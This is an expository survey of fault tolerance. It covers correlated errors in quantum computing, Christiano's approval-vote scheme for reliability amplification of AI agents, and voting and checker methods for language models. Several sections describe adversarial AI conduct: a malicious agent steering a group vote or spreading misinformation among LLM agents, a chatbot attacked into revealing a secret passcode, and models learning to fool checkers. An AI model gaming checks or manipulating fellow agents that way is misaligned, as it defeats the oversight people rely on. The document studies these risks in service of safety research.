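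These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and they are hard to check in a laboratory. Ng and Preskill point out that experimenters can't easily measure the largest possible effect of an interaction. This maximum also includes very rapid fluctuations in full, although they mostly average out during a gate. Ng and Preskill proved another version of the theorem for Gaussian noise, which is fully described by how strongly the bath's fluctuations at any two times are correlated. Experimenters can in principle measure these correlations.

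### Errors that depend on the encoded data

No code can correct certain correlated errors, even if they affect only one qubit. Ben-Aroya and Ta-Shma (2009), in *Approximate quantum error correction for correlated noise*, studied bit flips that occur only when the other qubits are in particular states.

The three-qubit code shows why such errors are harmful. Suppose a block is in the state α|000⟩ + β|111⟩ and the noise flips the first qubit only if the other two are both 1. The state becomes α|000⟩ + β|011⟩. The usual comparison of qubits finds either no error, which leaves |000⟩, or a flip of the first qubit, which the correction turns into |111⟩. In both cases α and β are lost, because measuring the syndrome has also measured the encoded value.

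Ben-Aroya and Ta-Shma proved that no quantum code can correct all such flips perfectly. Every state in such a code would need equal amplitudes for any two bit strings that differ in one position. The amplitudes would then be equal for all strings, and only one state has that property, so the code could not store anything.

Approximate correction is possible with codes built from states whose amplitudes rarely change when one bit flips, so a bit flip that depends on the other qubits has almost no effect. With n physical qubits, such a code can store about √n logical qubits with an error on the order of log n/√n. Phase flips that depend on the other qubits are worse, because no code can make the remaining error approach zero. Classical codes, however, can correct a limited number of flips even if an adversary reads the encoded message before choosing which bits to flip.

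These results are consistent with the threshold theorems. A flip that depends on the state of a whole block is an interaction among many qubits, and Preskill's condition allows such interactions only if they are extremely weak.

### Kalai's conjecture and the replies

The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts that any physical device can satisfy the conditions for fault tolerance. In 2006, he conjectured that entangled qubits always suffer correlated errors. Two qubits are entangled if neither has a definite state of its own, as in an equal superposition of |00⟩ and |11⟩. Kalai restated the conjecture in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (September 2026). It concerns errors that replace the joint state of two qubits with a completely random one.

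Standard noise models already include correlated errors when a gate acts on both qubits. Kalai's claim is about qubits that become entangled indirectly. In his example, one gate entangles qubits 1 and 2, and another entangles qubits 2 and 3. Measuring qubit 2 then leaves qubits 1 and 3 entangled, although no gate has acted on both. If each gate independently randomises its pair with probability t, qubits 1 and 3 are both randomised only if both gates fail, which has probability t². With t at 0.5 per cent, this is 0.0025 per cent. Kalai conjectures that the probability of a joint error remains comparable to t, however the qubits became entangled.

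Quantum codes entangle many qubits, so this would correlate errors across a whole block. Kalai illustrates the effect with a model in which each qubit is hit by an error with probability 2t/3 and each pair is hit together with probability t/3. He proves that when there are many qubits, the probability that at least a quarter of them are hit at once is at least about 0.22t. With t at 0.5 per cent, that would happen at least about once in 900 rounds, even with a larger code. Independent errors with the same average rate would almost never hit a quarter of a large block.

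In his 2012 paper, Preskill replied to Kalai and Alicki that large-scale quantum computing can fail in principle only if quantum mechanics breaks down or if overwhelming noise correlations are unavoidable in nature. He invited sceptics to explain why no engineer could build a device that meets his condition, and why classical computing would be physically possible but quantum computing would not. Kalai answers that he finds the rapid decay Preskill requires physically questionable, and that his own conjecture has no direct bearing on classical computers. He concedes that the conjecture doesn't identify a physical mechanism.

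Kalai also describes proving with Greg Kuperberg that fault tolerance is possible even if errors spread like a disease. Kuperberg thought this answered Kalai's scepticism, but Kalai concluded only that this kind of noise would have to depend on future operations as well as past ones to prevent fault tolerance. In another exchange, Craig Gidney used a simulator to show that the conjecture is incompatible with independent errors in a four-qubit example. Kalai accepts this because he intends the conjecture as a constraint on noise that standard models lack.

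The two sides disagree about what existing experiments show. One objection is that a circuit's accuracy falls with the number of gates roughly as it would if errors were independent. Kalai replies that this shows how often a run is free of errors, but not how many qubits an error affects. He proposes testing the conjecture directly by applying the indirect gate to sixteen known input states, reconstructing its effect, and checking whether the joint error is closer to t or t². To his knowledge, the conjecture is still open.

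Recent error-correction experiments make a strong version of the conjecture doubtful. On Quantinuum's Helios processor, a distance-7 code had a logical error rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per round. If t were 0.1 per cent, errors would hit at least a quarter of the qubits at once in about 2 × 10⁻⁴ of rounds in Kalai's illustrative model, roughly 40 times the measured logical error rate. Many of these events would cause logical errors in a distance-7 code. The conjecture could still hold with a much smaller t, but Kalai expects t to be comparable to the error rate of two-qubit gates.

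Kalai is also sceptical of the experimental record. He sees no conclusive evidence that anyone can run certain 20-qubit random circuits with a fidelity above 0.2 without classical computation influencing the reported results. He considers this task much easier than building good logical qubits.

### Error bursts on superconducting chips

Cosmic rays cause correlated errors, although Kalai excludes them from the mechanisms that might explain his conjecture. When ionising radiation hits a superconducting chip, vibrations spread through the material and break up pairs of electrons in many qubits. This creates quasiparticles, which can tunnel through a thin barrier in the qubit and absorb its energy. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* that affected qubits then lose their energy in less than a microsecond.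 This rapid loss continues for thousands of error-correction cycles, each about a microsecond long, and usually causes a logical error.

A burst of noise that causes errors in many qubits at once is a common-cause error. If one fatal burst occurs every ten seconds, the logical error rate can't fall below about 10⁻⁷ per cycle, however large the code is. With one fatal burst per hour, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle.

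Google's engineers reduced the problem through gap engineering: they changed the superconducting material on one side of each barrier so that most quasiparticles lack the energy to cross. According to Kurilovich and colleagues, the bursts that limit a simple error-correcting code on these chips are now typically hours apart instead of seconds apart. The chip recovers from a burst in about 1 millisecond, down from about 25.

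To find out why bursts still occur, Kurilovich and colleagues monitored 60 qubits on a gap-engineered Willow chip. They recorded 101 bursts in two hours, or one every 71 seconds. Many of these were presumably too weak to make a code fail. The qubits lost energy rapidly for only about 10 microseconds, less than a hundredth as long as on older chips. But the quasiparticles also lowered the qubits' frequencies by up to 3 megahertz for about a millisecond. A shift of 1 megahertz adds a full turn of phase in one cycle. When the researchers ran a code next to the monitored qubits, its errors rose at the same times and places as the phase errors.

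In the monitoring experiment, a standard control pulse that reverses slow phase drift removed the phase errors after the first 10 microseconds. The researchers also recommend traps that absorb vibrations or quasiparticles. Other proposals change the code or the decoder. *Iterative Decoding of Stabilizer Codes under Radiation-Induced Correlated Noise* (2026) describes a decoder that lowers the logical error rate by estimating quasiparticle density while it corrects errors.

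Errors can also persist in one place. In *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2026) looked for such errors with a stability experiment. This experiment repeats the same error checks on a patch that stores no logical qubit, and the combined result of the checks is known in advance. Each additional cycle gives the decoder more information for finding false results, so the logical error should fall by a constant factor per cycle if errors are independent.

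On a 7-by-7 qubit patch, the logical error at first fell by a factor of about 2 per cycle. After roughly ten cycles, the factor dropped to 1.1. On the fitted curve, the error after 60 cycles is about 10⁻⁵; had the initial trend continued, it would have been about 10⁻¹⁸.

The main cause was heat, which occasionally pushed a qubit into its third excited state, well above the two levels that store data. The chip cleared the second excited state in every cycle, but its reset procedure wasn't designed for the third. A qubit in that state corrupted neighbouring checks for several cycles in a row. A model based on separately measured heating rates reproduced the results without adjustable parameters.

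Because these errors are local and eventually end, they slow the decline of the logical error without stopping it. Ordinary storage experiments are much less sensitive to them, which helps explain why they had gone unnoticed. The team largely removed them with a "walking" circuit, in which qubits alternate between storing data and making measurements, so each is reset regularly. After 60 cycles, the logical error was at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of its value with the standard circuit. Radiation bursts kept it from falling further.

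## Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification

Gates and qubits have fixed functions, so an engineer knows what a working part should output. In a blog post of 20 October 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether redundancy could also work for agents whose tasks leave room for judgement. The post appears to be the first statement of the reliability problem for AI. Christiano had just proposed capability amplification, and he pointed out that naive versions of it make agents less reliable with every round.

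### What the proposal has to achieve

A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as the behaviour of an AI agent. Earlier that month, Christiano explained in *Capability amplification* (2016) what it means to build a better policy, A⁺, from a policy A. Whoever implements A⁺ can create and copy any number of agents that follow A, and think about the problem themselves. They have a time limit, for example one day, while A needs only one second.

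In Christiano's example, A can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person in charge asks A three simpler questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The last two replies are 360 grams and 2 kilograms, so sugar is about six times more soluble. A single wrong reply could make this conclusion wrong.

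Christiano calls a policy A ε-close to a benign policy if the total variation distance between A and some benign distribution over policies is at most ε. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. We can think of A as producing a benign agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The goal of reliability amplification is to use A to build a policy that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε.

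A benign policy has to be benign on every input. The randomness is in which agent we draw, whatever question we then ask, so each new draw is another chance to get a benign one. A policy that always fails on one rare question isn't ε-close to a benign policy for any ε below 1. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, security amplification.

The definition therefore assumes that errors are independent. It is otherwise pessimistic, because a bad agent may do the most harmful thing it can think of. The proofs of the quantum threshold theorem similarly let an adversary decide what faulty operations do.

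### The approval vote

Christiano's scheme for a single decision has five steps:

1. Draw three agents independently from A.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Ask each agent to propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent can approve as many proposals as it likes.
5. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If ε is 1 per cent, all three agents are benign 97.03 per cent of the time, and Christiano considers it clear that they will then choose a benign action. Two or three agents are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03 per cent. He does not try to save these runs, because the bad agents control the vote. In the remaining 2.94 per cent, exactly one agent is bad, and the outcome depends on whether the two benign agents can outvote it.

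Let b be the probability that the bad proposal wins in this last case. The error after one vote is then

δ = 3bε(1 − ε)² + 3ε² − 2ε³,

or roughly 3bε + 3ε². If the benign agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the choice is random and b is 1/3. The error then stays at about ε. If they always can, b is 0 and the error falls to about 3ε², as it does in a three-way vote with a perfect majority gate.

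The vote lowers the error if b is less than 1/3 and ε is less than (1 − 3b)/(2 − 3b), the unstable fixed point of this error map. For b = 0.1, ε must be below 41 per cent. Von Neumann's circuits could never be more reliable than the gate that took the last vote, but here an ordinary program can count the approvals. b already includes any mistakes the agents make in judging the proposals.

How well do benign agents have to judge? Suppose they approve every good proposal, while the bad agent approves only its own. Each benign agent also approves the bad proposal by mistake with probability q, independently of the other. Both good proposals then have two approvals. The bad proposal wins outright if both benign agents approve it, and wins a third of the time if only one does, so

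b = q² + ⅓ · 2q(1 − q) = (q² + 2q)/3.

If mistaken approvals occur 14 per cent of the time, b is 0.1 and the vote stops helping when q reaches about 41 per cent. If the two agents always make the same mistake together, b equals q and the limit is 33 per cent.

We can reduce the error further by treating each group of three as a single agent and holding another vote among three groups. The table assumes that b stays the same from round to round.

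| Rounds of voting | Agents | Error, b = 0.01 | Error, b = 0.1 | Error, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.059% | 0.32% | 0.91% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.0019% | 0.10% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.00006% | 0.030% | 0.76% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.000002% | 0.009% | 0.69% |

Christiano argued that any non-negligible advantage over chance would be enough, because repeated votes could turn it into a large reduction. This is correct, but a small advantage requires a very large number of agents. In a later post, he imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and wanted to reduce this to one day in a billion. This reduction takes 9 agents if b is 0.01 and 729 if b is 0.1. If b is 0.3, it takes 66 rounds of voting and about 3 × 10³¹ agents.

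If copies of an agent together make a billion decisions a day, a failure rate of one in a billion still means about one bad decision a day. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives such repeated exposure as one reason near-perfect alignment may not be enough.

### Can benign agents outvote a bad one?

Christiano hoped that benign agents can recognise each other, or recognise good actions, better than chance. Jury theorems, which generalise the one-half rule for majority votes, give conditions under which similar hopes are justified. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes one for approval voting, which assumes that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one. Karge and Rudolph (2022) proved a version that tolerates incompetent and even malicious voters, and they estimated how many agents it takes to find the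 true answer with a given probability. However, they assume that there is one true answer. Basic jury theorems also require independent votes, whereas Christiano's agents talk to each other first.

This conversation may help the bad agent more than the others. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a test in which copies of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, discussed news articles. One malicious agent received misinformation about the article and an opposing stance, while the others received truthful but partial evidence. The misinformation appeared in 58.9 per cent of the final outputs, and 37.4 per cent of the other agents repeated it in their conclusions. After three rounds of discussion, the group had kept 19.3 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 46.5 per cent without the malicious agent. The same model identified every piece of misinformation when it could read the whole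 article.

If b were 58.9 per cent, a vote would raise an error of 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. But the experiment doesn't measure b, because its agents did not hold an approval vote, each normal agent had only part of the evidence, and an output can contain a false claim without recommending a harmful action. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) uses a measure closer to q, the flip rate, which is how often honest agents abandon a correct answer in a debate with an adversarial peer.

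In distributed computing, an algorithm can guarantee agreement among N agents, B of which misbehave, only if N is at least 3B + 1 (*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 2026). A group with one bad agent would therefore need at least four members. This limit doesn't rule out Christiano's group of three, because it arises when a bad agent can tell different agents different things. A shared conversation and a public count prevent that.

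The same paper found that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the group is well within the limit. Classical filters, which discard extreme values before an agent updates its own, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. These filters work for numbers, but proposals for action usually have no natural order, so there are no extremes to discard.

### Decisions in sequence

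Most useful agents make many decisions in a row, and voting on each one separately doesn't work if the decisions belong to a plan. Suppose three agents are writing a program, each with a different design in mind. All three designs are good, but the first step of one makes little sense as part of another. Once a first step has been chosen, the group depends on the agent that proposed it, because the other two don't know how that agent meant to continue.

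A bad agent can exploit this by proposing a good first step. If the choice among three good proposals is random, the bad agent wins a third of the time and can then misbehave at a later step, when nobody can take over. The group contains one bad agent with probability about 3ε, so the probability of failure is about ε, the same as without the first vote.

Christiano's solution requires the agents to share their private state, meaning whatever an agent has worked out and would need later. For any private state that one agent could produce, the group must be able to produce a consensus version that serves the same purpose, so that if one agent fails, the others can continue from there. It would also be enough if any two agents could establish such a state and the third could settle later disagreements between them. Von Neumann had a related problem with memory, because errors in a bundle of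 wires could be corrected only if signals from different wires mixed.

Christiano gave no method for building a consensus state, and agreeing on a complicated plan is presumably harder than agreeing on a number. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents that included some bad ones could agree on a value. Most failures were losses of liveness, meaning that the group never reached a decision. An approval vote always produces a winner, so a group that failed in this way could still choose an individual action, but it would have no shared plan.

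### Why ordinary redundancy is not enough

*Iterated Amplification*, part of an AI safety textbook, presents reliability amplification as ordinary redundancy. In its example, three instances of a language model analyse the same patient's symptoms, and the diagnosis that at least two agree on is chosen. Majority voting suits diagnosis because there is usually one correct answer, but Christiano wrote that the problem he was addressing was considerably more subtle.

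Working copies of a circuit component all give the same output, but a request for a plan or an essay has many good answers, and working copies of an agent may all give different ones. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and 1 bad one, with each agent choosing among the 100 at random. Three agents all give different answers about 97 per cent of the time, so there is usually no majority. Asking more agents doesn't help, because each of the 100 answers appears about equally often. If agents with good answers can't recognise other good answers, the error rate can't fall below 1 per cent.

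This is why the proposal uses approval voting. A benign agent can approve a good proposal that differs from its own, so the two benign agents can defeat the bad one even if their own proposals differ. However, they have to judge proposals they didn't think of, which a majority gate doesn't require.

The scheme also requires agents of roughly equal ability. If the lottery usually produces a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence, Christiano expects any such scheme to fail, because the superintelligence would dominate the discussion. Logic circuits don't have this problem, because a faulty gate can send a wrong signal to a working one but can't make it malfunction.

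Even a bad agent that can't get its own proposal accepted may decide which of the two benign proposals is accepted. Suppose each benign proposal has a 20 per cent chance of containing a flaw that only the bad agent can see. A random choice between the two would be flawed 20 per cent of the time. If the bad agent has the deciding vote, it can pick a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which is 36 per cent of the time. Benign agents as capable as the bad one could see the flaws too and prefer the better proposal. Equal ability is a more plausible assumption for copies of one model, which should normally be about equally capable, than for a mixed group.

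Finally, ordinary redundancy triples the resources needed but leaves each copy's work unchanged. In Christiano's scheme, agents have to spend part of their limited time arguing and criticising each other's proposals, so they have less time to think about their own. He did not know whether anything could make up for this.

### Trading capability for reliability

Reliability amplification makes agents somewhat less capable because they have less time to think. Capability amplification makes them more capable but less reliable. Christiano hoped that combining them could improve both capability and reliability.

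A reliability step divides the error by a factor R and reduces capability by an amount Δ. A capability step multiplies the error by R′ and increases capability by Δ′. R′ is about 3 in the salt and sugar example, which needs three replies, and about 10 for a naive combination of ten decisions.

In the favourable case, the vote reduces the error superlinearly, from ε to o(ε), which becomes negligible compared with ε as ε approaches zero. The best case is b = 0, where x becomes about 3x². Suppose that each vote reduces capability by 1.5 units, while each capability step adds 1 unit and multiplies the error by 10. A round of one vote followed by two capability steps then turns x into 300x² and gains half a unit of capability. The error shrinks if it starts below the threshold of 1/300, or about 0.33 per cent. An initial error of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent after one round and 0.0027 per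 cent after two, while an initial error of 0.5 per cent rises to 0.75 and then 1.7 per cent.

Christiano's general argument has the same form. Some number N of capability steps, which doesn't depend on ε, makes up for the capability lost in one reliability step. The N steps multiply the error by a constant, but the reliability step reduces it superlinearly, which outweighs any constant if ε is small enough.

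However, he thought that a linear reduction was more likely, since benign agents will sometimes fail to agree or to notice a bad proposal. For small ε, the vote then only multiplies the error by 3b, so R is 1/(3b). If we take n reliability steps for every n′ capability steps, the error doesn't grow as long as n log R ≥ n′ log R′, and capability rises if n′Δ′ > nΔ. Some choice of n and n′ satisfies both conditions exactly when

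Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained, with reliability measured on a logarithmic scale. With b at 0.1, R is 3.3. If a capability step gains 1 unit and multiplies the error by 10, each vote can lose at most 0.52 units of capability. If each vote loses 0.25 units, a capability step followed by two votes gains half a unit and reduces the error by 10 per cent. If each vote loses 0.6 units, the two votes lose 1.2 units, more than the step gains. With b at 0.3, each vote can lose at most 0.046 units, because each capability step then needs about 22 votes.

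This condition doesn't depend on the starting error. Developers can get below the threshold by making the original agents more reliable if the reduction is superlinear, but if it is linear and the condition fails, this only delays the problem, because each further gain in capability multiplies the error by at least a fixed factor. Christiano considered it quite plausible that the condition holds, but "definitely not a sure thing". The combined procedure would also have to use little enough computation to provide rewards in training.

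Both calculations treat capability as a single number, but *Capability amplification* defines one policy as at least as good as another only if we would be at least as happy with it in every situation that might arise. If one policy is better at mathematics but worse at planning, neither is better overall. Extra capability steps might therefore not restore the ability that voting weakens.

Christiano also assumed that enough capability steps will always make up for the capability lost in a vote. In *Capability amplification*, he treated this as an open question and looked for obstructions, meaning levels of ability that amplification can't get past. One example, which he called a hard problem, was how people who have never encountered calculus, each working for only one day, could jointly write a good textbook on general relativity.

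### When the overseer provides a reward

Christiano thought reliability amplification was necessary if agents learn by imitation, since they copy failures too. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn high rewards, already provides some protection. If the reward is the overseer's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overseer fails 1 per cent of the time, those failures change the average reward for any action by at most 0.01.

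Suppose a good action deserves a rating of 0.9 and a harmful one deserves 0, but the overseer errs 1 per cent of the time. If its errors are as misleading as possible, the average ratings become 0.891 and 0.01. The good action still has the higher average, so a well-trained agent always chooses it.

This protection fails when the true difference between two ways of behaving is about 0.01 or less. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly except for causing a disaster one time in 200. If perfect behaviour earns a rating of 1 and a disaster earns 0, the disasters reduce the average reward by 0.005. Misleading ratings could hide that difference, even though reliability amplification is meant to prevent rare disasters. Averaging also fails if the overseer misjudges the same action every time.

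Christiano also pointed out that training may never be precise enough to remove every bad decision, and that capability amplification could make the small remaining probability of a bad decision too large.

### Gaps in the argument

The scheme's arithmetic assumes that three benign agents always reach a benign decision. Christiano later acknowledged that a group of cooperative members can still go wrong, for example by spreading harmful ideas or carrying out a search whose purpose no member understands. If three benign agents choose badly 0.1 per cent of the time and b is 0.1, repeated voting can't bring the error below about 0.14 per cent. Distillation adds a similar limit, because the trained model is only as reliable as its training procedure.

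Christiano included the approval vote in his code for ALBA, a candidate scheme for training an aligned AI system. After adding the vote, he moved one item on his list of problems from "will fail" to "needs improvement", though not on the basis of an experiment. In *alba*, the repository that contains the code, he describes the system as theoretical and runs it with stand-ins for powerful AI. He lists "deal-breaking problems" and warns that the system definitely wouldn't be aligned if someone used it with powerful AI.

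## Voting and checking over many steps with language models

Christiano's vote was only a proposal, but researchers have since tried simpler kinds of redundancy on language models. They either ask a model the same question several times and take a vote on the answers, or pass each answer to a checker, often another call to the same model, and discard those it rejects. In both cases an ordinary program usually counts the votes or approvals, so the limits on noisy voting gates don't apply.

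### Leading by k votes

A three-way vote uses three replies even when the first two agree. A more efficient rule is to keep sampling replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose there are two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others.

To find the error rate, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and switch every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has the same length, but k right votes have become wrong ones, so its probability is lower by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. This factor is the same for every such pair of sequences. It therefore gives the odds that the right answer wins, and the error per step is

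1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

Each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99. At that accuracy, about one step in 970,000 goes wrong with k = 3, and about one in 96 million with k = 4. The chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error is about 34 per cent with k = 3 and 99 per cent with k = 4.

The rule uses few votes because it adds more only when the early ones disagree. With p at 0.99 and k at 3, it needs 3.06 votes per step on average and errs about a tenth as often as a majority vote of five.

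The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows what is needed for at least a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 403 | about 20,000 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

With two candidate answers, voting helps only if each reply is more than half likely to be right. With more candidates, the right answer only has to be more likely than each wrong one, so voting can work even when most replies are wrong.

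### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* tested this rule on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a system called MAKER. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Apple researchers had found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose AI lab led the MAKER work.

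MAKER makes separate model calls for each move. Each call receives the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. A program counts identical replies as votes and passes the winning position to the next step.

The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. The researchers first measured error rates on a sample of steps, then chose k = 3, the smallest value that gave a projected 95 per cent chance of a perfect run. At k = 3, the formula requires single replies to be wrong less than about 0.36 per cent of the time.

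They also discarded any reply that had the wrong format or was longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). In long replies, the model was often repeating the same reasoning. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies.

MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move. It used at least three replies per move, more than 3.1 million in total. The researchers estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, though one move needed 18 rounds. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times, which suggests errors were close to independent on most steps.

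The researchers divided the task into single moves and supplied the strategy, so every step had exactly one correct answer. They instructed the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the remaining turns to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. They acknowledge that a short program could follow the same instructions, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long plan without errors. The experiment shows that voting can stop errors from accumulating when each step is small and has one right answer, but it doesn't test judgements that can have more than one good answer.

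Keeping the cost down depends on small steps. If one call has to produce m moves, all of them are right with probability p^m, so the chance that two replies match falls quickly as m grows. With p at 0.99 and k fixed, the paper's cost formula gives about 2.7 times the cost of single-move calls for 100 moves per call, and about 23,000 times for 1,000.

A preliminary experiment in the same paper comes closer to recursive oversight. The model itself split multiplication problems into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, repeating this up to a fixed depth. A problem can be split in many reasonable ways, so the system could not count identical replies as votes. Instead, it used other calls to the model to vote for one of several proposed splits, and later for one of several combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and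 about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Unlike the intermediate splits, the final product still had a single answer that could be checked.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as structurally matching its theory, in which local checks bring the error close to zero even in deep networks. But the theory covers only sound checks, which never certify a false claim. It excludes general debate between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

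### How a check changes the odds

A checker doesn't need the right answers to be identical. It only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose that a model gives a right answer with probability p, and that a checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. An answer is then both right and accepted with probability pβ, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)α. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

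(p/(1 − p)) · (β/α).

The check multiplies the original odds by the likelihood ratio β/α, which Aksu writes as Λ. If several checkers all accept, and their errors are independent on both right and wrong answers, their ratios multiply. A vote in the ahead-by-k rule works the same way, with a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p).

In Aksu's example, the model is right 55 per cent of the time, and each checker accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A right answer is therefore four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so one acceptance raises the odds of being right from 1.22 to 4.89 and the accuracy to 83 per cent. After five acceptances, the error is 0.08 per cent. About 18 per cent of answers pass all five checkers, so the procedure takes about 33 calls on average, including the rejected attempts. The ahead-by-k rule would need about 350 votes to bring the error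 below 0.1 per cent. Checking takes fewer calls here because the checkers are much better at judging answers than the model is at producing them.

Aksu states the result as a dichotomy:

- If Λ is greater than 1, enough independent checks can make the error as small as we like. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the reliability required.
- If Λ equals 1, the verdict carries no information, and no number of such checks improves on the original answer.

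The checker is useful unless the ratio is exactly 1. If the ratio is below 1, we can reverse the verdicts and accept what the checker rejects.

This condition is much weaker than the fault-tolerance thresholds for circuits and quantum computers, to which Aksu compares it. A checker that accepts 51 per cent of right answers and 49 per cent of wrong ones would satisfy it, but a three-input voting gate that fails 49 per cent of the time is useless. Aksu's calculation includes the checkers' mistakes in α and β and assumes that the step combining their verdicts never fails, whereas the last gate in a noisy circuit can fail.

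If this last step instead lets an answer through with probability ε whatever the checkers decide, wrong answers pass at least that often, so the combined ratio can't exceed 1/ε. With ε at 1 per cent and a model that is right 55 per cent of the time, the odds that an accepted answer is right never rise above 122 to 1. The error therefore stays above 0.8 per cent however many checkers we add, which is the kind of floor that von Neumann found.

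### Checks in a tree

Aksu also applies the calculation to recursive decomposition. If a tree has N points at which a model answers a question or combines answers, the probability that the final answer is wrong is at most N times the error probability at each point. A tree that branches three ways at each of four levels has 121 such points. To keep the final error to 1 per cent, each point needs an error below about 0.008 per cent, which takes seven checks with a ratio of 4. With the same figures as before, the whole tree requires about 8,400 calls, but without checks its final answer would almost never be right.

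If checkers are equally good at every level, the number of checks per point grows only in proportion to the depth of the tree. But near the root, a checker may have to judge a long argument instead of a simple fact. If the ratio there falls from 4 to 1.1, each point needs about 97 checks instead of seven. Requiring all 97 checks to pass would also reject almost every right answer unless β is very close to 1.

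Another problem is that the model may learn to satisfy the checker. The ratio that matters is then β divided by the rate at which the checker accepts the most convincing wrong answers the model can find. If the checker accepts those as readily as right answers, its effective ratio is 1, even if it was good at spotting ordinary mistakes. Aksu considers proof checkers safe from this problem because they accept only valid proofs, however the model found them, but learned reward models often aren't safe from it.

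*Odds Law* contains these derivations but no experiments. Its mathematics allows a question to have many acceptable answers, but each answer must be clearly right or wrong.

### Regenerating rejected answers

Requiring every checker to accept is wasteful if checkers often reject good answers. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, require only some to accept. A model generates a reply, and n independent calls vote on whether it is acceptable. If at least k approve, the program accepts the reply. Otherwise, the model generates a new one and the process repeats.

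They tested the method on two prompts, each chosen because it often made a model fail:

- GPT-4o-mini had to solve a quadratic equation problem with the answer 7, after which a scripted user insisted that the answer was 5. The model's next answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. A single checker approved 73 per cent of right answers and 21 per cent of wrong ones.
- A customer-service chatbot based on GPT-3.5 had instructions to keep a passcode secret. One attack made it reveal the passcode in 11 of 50 trials. A single checker approved 95 per cent of safe replies and 18 per cent of unsafe ones.

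With six checkers, the failure rate fell from 62 to 15.6 per cent in the mathematics task and from 22 to 3.2 per cent in the passcode task. In the mathematics task, this multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 8.8, compared with 3.5 for approval by a single checker, and cost 6.6 times as much as using the model without checks.

The paper gives the approval threshold as four of six, but the failure rates it predicts, 15.5 and 2.2 per cent, match its formula for a threshold of three. For a threshold of four, the formula gives 3.7 and 0.35 per cent. The measured rates are much closer to the predictions for three, so the experiments probably used that threshold.

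The mathematics problem had one right answer. The chatbot could give many acceptable replies, but there was a clear criterion for judging them, which was whether they revealed anything about the passcode. Both tasks required only one accepted reply, so neither tests how errors build up over a sequence of steps.

Watts and Sokol also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks rises. They estimate that reaching one failure in a trillion on the mathematics task would cost between 50 and 109 times as much as an unchecked answer, extrapolating far beyond their 1,000 accepted replies. The proof requires that the reply with the highest approval rate be safe. As n and k rise together, replies with lower approval rates become less likely to pass, until almost every accepted reply is the one with the highest rate. If that reply is unsafe, stricter checking eventually makes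 failure almost certain. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully verify this condition when the number of possible replies is enormous.

### Failing to propose and failing to select

Even a perfect checker can't help if the model never produces a good answer. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates proposal errors, where none of the candidates is good, from selection errors, where a good candidate exists but the system picks a bad one.

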